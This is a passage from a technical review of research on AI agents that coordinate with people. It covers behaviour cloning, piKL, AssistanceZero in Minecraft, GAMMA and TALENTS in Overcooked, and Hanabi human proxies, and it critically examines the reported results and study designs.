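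| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* | 73 | 2 | 200 steps | Cross-Environment Co-Play (own method) |

Researchers train the rival agents they compare with their own method, and the details of that training can greatly affect the results. In 2021, Fictitious Co-Play clearly beat self-play when paired with people, but it was barely ahead in Kang and colleagues' trial. They used 30 saved partners instead of 96 and saved the first copies a third of the way through training, so none of the partners were untrained. They also list only five generated environments for their version of Jha and colleagues' method, and they tuned their own method separately for each kitchen. Their trial is good evidence for State-Blocked Coordination, but it doesn't reliably show how well the older methods can do.

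Short games add noise and favour agents that start well. When a game has only two or three deliveries, one wasted minute or one extra soup changes a person's score considerably. A longer session might narrow the differences between agents as people learn an agent's routine, or widen them as an agent with memory learns theirs. The participants were mostly crowd workers who had just met the agent, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do with someone who shares a kitchen with it for months.

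Ahmad and colleagues' study allows a rough estimate of the transfer gap. Their agent trained with 16 varied partners and chooses between several learned skills according to how its partner behaves. To compare it with HiPT, an older agent of similar design, they paired both agents first with unseen artificial partners and then with 24 crowd workers. The comparison here covers three of the five kitchens.

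| Kitchen | New agent, unseen artificial partners | New agent, people | HiPT, unseen artificial partners | HiPT, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 141 | 198 | 86 | 136 |
| Counter Circuit | 60 | 63 | 38 | 40 |
| Coordination Ring | 115 | 60 | 96 | 46 |

Averaged over all five kitchens, scores fell by 11% for the new agent and 14% for HiPT when people replaced the artificial partners. But both agents did much better with people in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work in a separate area, and lost about half their score in Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to get past each other. This suggests that even varied training partners had not prepared them for how people move around a shared path.

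The estimate assumes that games were equally long with both kinds of partner. The figures also need some caution because the paper reports gains of 22% to 47% over HiPT with people, but its table implies gains of 30% to 75%.

None of these trials tests whether an agent can infer a person's goal, because everyone has the same goal of making soup. Strouse and colleagues say they designed their agents for a single task, not to infer human preferences in general.

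A classifier like the one that predicted partners' skill from the agent's memory could test more directly whether a helper infers people's goals correctly. Researchers could train it on the memory of a fruit-game helper, using artificial partners whose goals they know, and then apply it while the helper plays with people who have each been secretly assigned a fruit. If the classifier predicted lemons when the person wanted plums, that would suggest the helper had inferred the wrong goal, even if the pair went on to score well.

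## Training partners modelled on human data

Designers can record people doing the task, fit a human model to the recordings and use that model as the training partner, instead of guessing how people will behave. Training takes far more episodes than anyone recorded, and many of them lead to situations that the recordings don't cover.

### How a clone drifts

Behaviour cloning turns each moment of a recording into a training example. The input is what the person could see, including the goal, and the right answer is the action they took next. The network gives every possible action a probability, and its penalty is

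−log P(the action the person took | what they saw and the goal),

averaged over all the recordings. This penalty ignores what happens after the action, which becomes a problem once the clone acts by itself. Someone building a brick wall rarely knocks out a finished brick, so the recordings contain few examples of anyone repairing the hole. If the clone knocks one out, it is in a situation that its training barely covered. Its next prediction is less reliable, and another mistake takes it further from anything a person did.

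In a simplified worst case, a clone has a 0.1% chance at each step of making its first mistake, and it never recovers. On average, about 5 steps go wrong in an episode of 100 steps and about 19 in an episode of 200. For a small error rate ε and an episode of T steps, the number is roughly εT²/2, because a longer episode gives the clone more chances to make that first mistake and leaves more steps after it.

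More data doesn't necessarily solve this. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, researchers trained two clones on 101,096 two-player games of Hanabi. When the clones played with copies of themselves, one scored zero in 11% of games and the other in 18%. Two clones trained on 46,525 three-player games scored zero in 66% and 76% of games. In the 3,079 human games the researchers published, nobody scored below 13.

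### Planning that stays close to the clone

Jacob, Wu and colleagues introduced a method called piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). It searches for rewarding actions but penalises behaviour that the clone considers unlikely. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) gives the quantity that each player maximises as

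expected reward − λ × D(π‖τ).

Here π is the player's behaviour, τ is the clone's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A large λ keeps the player close to the clone, and a small one lets it pursue reward. For a single decision, the best solution gives each action a probability proportional to

P(action under the clone) × e^(reward/λ).

In an invented example, a builder has three options.

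| Action | Reward | Clone | piKL, λ = 5 | piKL, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a block that the house needs | 1 | 60% | 65% | 92% |
| Walk about | 0 | 39% | 34% | 8% |
| Knock out a finished block | −1 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.03% |

With the smaller λ, the builder almost never makes the mistake that might have started the clone's drift, but it still spends some time walking about, as people do. Jacob and colleagues found that in chess and Go, this kind of search predicted human moves better than imitation alone and also played better. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, it predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better.

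piKL also poses a risk for goal inference, because it can remove people's habits along with the clone's mistakes. For example, the shopper who inspects the alternative fruit first takes only 40% of their steps towards the fruit they want, and a perfect clone would copy this habit. If a step towards the right fruit is worth one point more than a step away, the same arithmetic shows that piKL with λ = 1 raises the 40% to 64%. A helper trained with this partner would learn to treat a step towards a fruit as evidence that the shopper wants it, when the real shopper's step is evidence that they want the other one. With λ = 5 the figure is 45%, so the partner keeps the habit.

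### A helper that cannot see the blueprint

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues used piKL to train a helper for a task with far more possible goals than the fruit game. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, guided by a transparent blueprint that the helper can't see. The site is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each cell is either empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Both players can walk, place blocks and break them. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each incorrect one.

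The helper's task is easier than the number of possible blueprints, more than 10⁴⁰⁰, suggests. The blueprints come from houses that people built for an earlier study, so their walls, floors and roofs continue in predictable ways. The helper can also do some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, while knowing little about the rest of the house.

Ordinary reinforcement learning still failed with a clone as the training partner. The first helper built none of the house, and the best of many improved versions built 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noisy rewards. Most blocks that an untrained helper places are wrong, so early in training it mainly learns to place none.

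Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A network with a memory takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each kind of block in every cell of the blueprint
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- a suggestion for the helper's own next action
- an estimate of the points still to come.

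During training, the program has access to the blueprint and the partner's next action, so it can correct the helper's first two outputs directly. The helper doesn't have to work out from the score what a half-built wall means.

To choose an action, the helper simulates what might follow, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, it picks an action that has looked promising or that it has seldom tried, then draws a reply from its predictions about the person. It can't know how many points the two actions would earn, because that depends on the blueprint, so it uses the average

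Σ P(blueprint | history) × points under that blueprint, summed over all blueprints.

For example, if the network gives a cell an 80% chance of holding stone and a 20% chance of staying empty, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. At 50% it is worth nothing, so the helper does better to wait or work elsewhere. Each simulation runs until it reaches a new situation, where the network estimates the points still to be earned. The helper runs 100 simulations per action in training and 20 when tested, and favours the actions it has explored most.

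With the same clone as its partner, this helper built 27% of the house and reduced the partner's place and break actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well without the search after training, which suggests that the network had learned to choose good actions directly. A version without memory contributed nothing, as expected if the helper must remember what the person did to infer what they are building.

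### Eight models of the same builders

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes. In half the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. They trained one clone on the solo recordings, one on the assisted recordings and one on all 18, then made a piKL model from each clone. Two other models used no human data and learned to maximise reward, one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other with AlphaZero, which also plans ahead.

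The prediction error in the table is the behaviour cloning penalty on real people's actions, so lower is better. The last three columns give the share of the house that each model completes when it builds alone.

| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with helper | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
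| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo recordings | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted recordings | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all recordings | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo recordings | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted recordings | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
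| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means that the clone typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the action the person took, which is good when there are over 20,000 possible actions. PPO typically assigned that action a probability of about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than treating every action as equally likely. Both reward-maximising models also built more than twice as much as people did in the first five minutes.

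The clones predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. The piKL models predicted actions slightly less well but built at close to the human pace, partly because the researchers tuned how closely piKL follows the clone to match people's speed. With a looser setting, piKL completed 60% of the house in five minutes, and with a tighter one it completed 36%. Still, a single setting fits the human figures fairly well throughout the episode, which tuning alone wouldn't guarantee.

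Next, they trained a separate helper with each of the eight models and tested every helper with all eight, over 100 houses per pairing. The helpers trained with piKL models seemed best overall, measured by how much of the house the pair completed and how much work the helper saved its partner. Those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. The task and the training algorithm stayed the same, so this is a controlled comparison of training partners. But it favours human data because six of the eight test partners came from the same 18 recordings.

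### Sixteen builders and three helpers

For the live study, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the helper trained with the piKL model based on all 18 recordings. They gave each of the 16 participants a different house, which neither the helper nor its human model had been trained on. Each participant built the same house five times. The first time was alone, for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an imitation-trained assistant and with a human expert. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. The human expert couldn't see the blueprint either, so that condition shows roughly how useful a skilled person can be just by watching.

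The imitation-trained assistant first learned from 10,000 episodes to predict a simulated builder's actions without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then trained it to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. In simulation, it built about 3% of the house.

People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either side of these ratings. In simulation, with the piKL model as the builder, AssistanceZero had cut the builder's place and break actions by 27%, from 245 to 179.

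Participants were particularly impressed that the helper learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls one block too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. Copying the person's movements would not explain this, so the episode is good evidence that the helper had revised its estimate of the intended house.

The live study doesn't isolate the effect of the human model, because only the piKL-trained version of the helper was tested with people. A helper trained with a plain clone, or even with AlphaZero, might have earned similar ratings. Comparing the helper with the imitation-trained assistant doesn't isolate the effect either, because that assistant was trained by a different method altogether. The study also doesn't report how accurately the helper inferred the blueprints, although the helper's network gives probabilities for every cell and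 the researchers could have compared these with the real house.

Participants knew that the helper couldn't see the blueprint, so they may have built in a way that showed it what they wanted. The piKL partner did not do this deliberately, because it planned as if the helper would do nothing. If Milli and Dragan's result about literal and pedagogic robots carries over, this mismatch is safer than training a helper to expect deliberate demonstrations and then pairing it with people who don't give them.

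DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) also used a learned model in place of a person, but the goals were given in language, so it is only weak evidence about inferring goals from people's actions.

### Sampling new partners

A single clone tends to average over the people it learned from. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, proposed GAMMA, a method that can produce a different partner for every episode. It uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a player's behaviour in a recorded game into 16 numbers, z. A decoder network then uses z and what has happened so far to predict the player's next action. Training rewards accurate predictions and keeps the values of z close to a standard bell curve.

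Once trained, the decoder can act as a partner. The program draws a new z at the start of each episode, and the decoder uses it to choose actions until the episode ends. If one z produces a cook who passes onions over the counter and another produces a cook who carries them round, a value in between may produce a cook who sometimes passes them and sometimes carries them. The training recordings can come from people, artificial partners or both.

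Liang and colleagues also used a small number of human games. They trained the model on 100,000 simulated games, adjusted it with the human games, and then drew partners from around the human players' average z.

Eighty people recruited online tested the resulting agents in one-minute games of Overcooked. The games took place in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a variation in which the cooks can make either onion or tomato soup.

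| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, original method | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Two-soup kitchen, original method | Two-soup kitchen, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Clone or recordings of people | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

GAMMA significantly improved scores in six of the eight direct comparisons. The exceptions were MEP in Counter Circuit and human data alone in the two-soup kitchen, where the score fell. Liang and colleagues state that their best agent beat the strongest rivals by 60% and 43%, but the margins in their table are 20% in Counter Circuit and 9% in the two-soup kitchen. The 9% margin, over the agent trained with a clone, is not significant (p = 0.43).

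The last two MEP rows come closest to showing what human data adds when agents are tested with real people. Both agents trained with partners from a generative model, and the main difference is that the second agent's model was adjusted using human recordings. The second agent scored 10 points higher in Counter Circuit and 5 points higher in the two-soup kitchen. Judging by the standard errors, the 10-point difference is probably real, but the 5-point difference could be chance.

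The generative model can't invent strategies that its data lacks. CoMeDi's partners never learned to use tomatoes, so neither did the partners that GAMMA generated from them, and both agents did badly in the two-soup kitchen. Results also seem to depend on the test. *CooT* (2025) reran GAMMA with its official code and tested it with simulated partners, and GAMMA scored only 30 in Coordination Ring. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) uses an adversary to search the same kind of model for partners that the agent handles badly, and reports better results with people.

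### Recognising a partner during the game

GAMMA exposes an agent to many partners but doesn't tell it which one it is working with. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced TALENTS, a method that gives the agent this information. Its generative model learned only from artificial partners, so it isn't a model of people, but the same method could use recordings of people.

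TALENTS groups similar values of z into clusters, each representing a type of partner, and gives the agent its partner's type during training. With a new person, the agent starts with equal weight on every type. After each of the person's actions, it multiplies each type's weight by a factor that increases with how well that type predicted the action. It then shares a small part of the total weight equally among all the types and acts as if the person were the type with the most weight.

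The sharing step matters when people change their approach. Suppose there are two types, and each action is three times as likely under the person's current type as under the other. If a person behaves like the first type for 100 actions and then switches to the second, an agent without sharing needs another 100 actions before the two weights are equal. An agent that shares out 2% of the weight after every action favours the second type after four. The same rule could help a goal-inferring agent recover from an early mistake or notice that a person has changed their goal. It wouldn't correct for the shopper's habit, since most of the shopper's steps would still favour the wrong fruit.

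In the live trial, 119 people played three four-minute rounds of a more complicated version of Overcooked, one each with TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent trained directly with a population of partners. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both other agents. People also found it more fluent and trustworthy than the population-trained agent, though not significantly more so than GAMMA. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging from the reported statistics, about 86 people remained for the scores and 64 for the ratings.

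They also slowed all the agents down. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a fuller account of the work, explains that people take only three or four actions per second in a game designed for ten. Slowing the agents makes the comparison between them fairer, but it also removes a difference between people and artificial partners that an agent would otherwise have to handle.

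### Whether proxies rank agents as people do

A human proxy can be useful for comparing agents as long as the agents rank in the same order with it as with people, even if their scores are much higher or lower. In Kang and colleagues' trial, the agent that came first with the proxy also came first with people, but in the Overcooked trial with 36 students, the agent that came first with the proxy came only third with people.

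Liang and colleagues found one reason why a proxy can mislead. When they tested agents with a clone of held-out players, the agent trained with a clone did about as well as the one trained with both simulated and human data. With people in Counter Circuit, the first agent scored 54 and the second scored 91. An agent trained with one clone can learn to exploit weaknesses that another clone shares but people don't. A proxy is therefore least reliable for comparing agents when one of them trained with a model of the same kind.

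The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* reduces the weaknesses of its Hanabi clones by training them further with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the original clone. Like piKL, a closely related method, this gives up some accuracy in predicting human moves in return for stronger play. The resulting two-player proxies predict 63% of human moves, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones they came from, but they score zero in no more than 0.1% of games with copies of themselves.

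| Two-player agent | Human games used in training | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.1 |
| Self-play | 0 | 10.2 |
| Other-Play | 0 | 13.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0 | 14.0 |
| Trained with a clone | 1,858 | 19.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 0 | 21.0 |
| Trained with a clone | The full dataset | 22.6 |

Off-belief learning, Other-Play and self-play rank in the same order with the proxies as with an older Hanabi clone, and people also scored higher with Other-Play than with self-play. The scores look less trustworthy than the order, because the older clone scored less than one point with a self-play agent, while the new proxies score ten. These were different self-play agents, which may explain part of the difference.

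The designers checked that the proxies were humanlike by comparing them with recorded games and with the clones. For example, the proxies give hints about as often as people do and have about as much information about a card before playing it. These checks can't show how a person would react to an unfamiliar agent, because the recordings contain only people playing with people. The designers acknowledge that the ultimate test would be to have people play with the proxies, which they leave to future work.

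Rankings may also depend on which people test the agents. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hanabi experts and two artificial agents, one based on piKL, played with strangers of varying skill. Both agents outscored the experts overall. They tended to score higher than the experts when partnered with non-experts, but the experts did clearly better when partnered with other experts. Each group played few games, but the pattern suggests that testing with a proxy for the average player could favour the wrong agent for experts.

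### How much human data, and whose

Eighteen recordings were enough to make a useful partner in Minecraft. People finish most of a house in about 20 minutes, so this is probably several hours of play. Liang and colleagues needed similarly little data, with 15 long games for one kitchen and 38 shorter ones for the other. But in Hanabi, an agent trained with a partner cloned from 1,858 games did worse with the proxies than an agent trained by off-belief learning, which uses no human data. Beating off-belief learning took the full dataset, and that result may be inflated because the proxies were made from the same games.

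The difference is probably that planning can replace more of the human data in Minecraft than in Hanabi. In Minecraft, piKL can get most of a builder's competence from the blueprint and the rules, so it needs the recordings only for the human pace and manner. Hanabi players rely on conventions that planning can't reveal. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.4 with the two-player proxies, and 9.9 when its instructions included a written description of the players' conventions. Such a description is far easier to obtain than 100,000 games, but only where people have written their conventions down.

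Small datasets also make training fragile. In an early test with people in the two-soup kitchen, Liang and colleagues' agent scored 34 when they used the human games to adjust their whole generative model, and 104 when they adjusted only the decoder. Training for the Minecraft clones included shuffling the block types to create extra examples and randomly switching off parts of the network. Removing either technique raised prediction error from 1.89 to about 2.5.

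More games don't ensure a wider range of people. All the Hanabi games come from one website and follow the same family of conventions. The five Minecraft builders were four men and one woman, and only one had never played before. A novice who digs in the wrong place, or an older person who stops to find the right key, would have little influence on a model fitted to such data.

GAMMA's human-centred sampling could make this worse for unusual people. It draws partners from around the average of everyone recorded, with a fixed spread, so the further someone is from that average, the fewer training partners resemble them. Liang and colleagues hope that methods like theirs will eventually help robots to assist elderly and disabled people. In their live trial, 83% of participants were aged 37 or under and 6% were 49 or older, so they could hardly have detected whether the agent worked less well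 for the people they hope to help.
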